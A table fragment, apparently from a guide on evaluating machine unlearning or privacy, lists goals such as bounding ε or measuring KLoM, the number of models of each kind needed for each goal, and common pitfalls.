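| Find differences among 1,000 photographs | 9 of each kind, or 50 to 60 to detect a shift of one standard deviation reliably | Real differences go undetected |
| Support a lower bound on ε of 1, 3 or 5 | 12, 76 or 550 of each kind, if the attack makes no errors | Choosing the attack on the models used to test it |
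| Measure KLoM for each photograph | About 100 of each kind | Empty histogram bins inflate the score |
| Show that average accuracy is within half a point of retraining | 69 of each kind if the true averages are equal | Choosing the tolerance after seeing the results |
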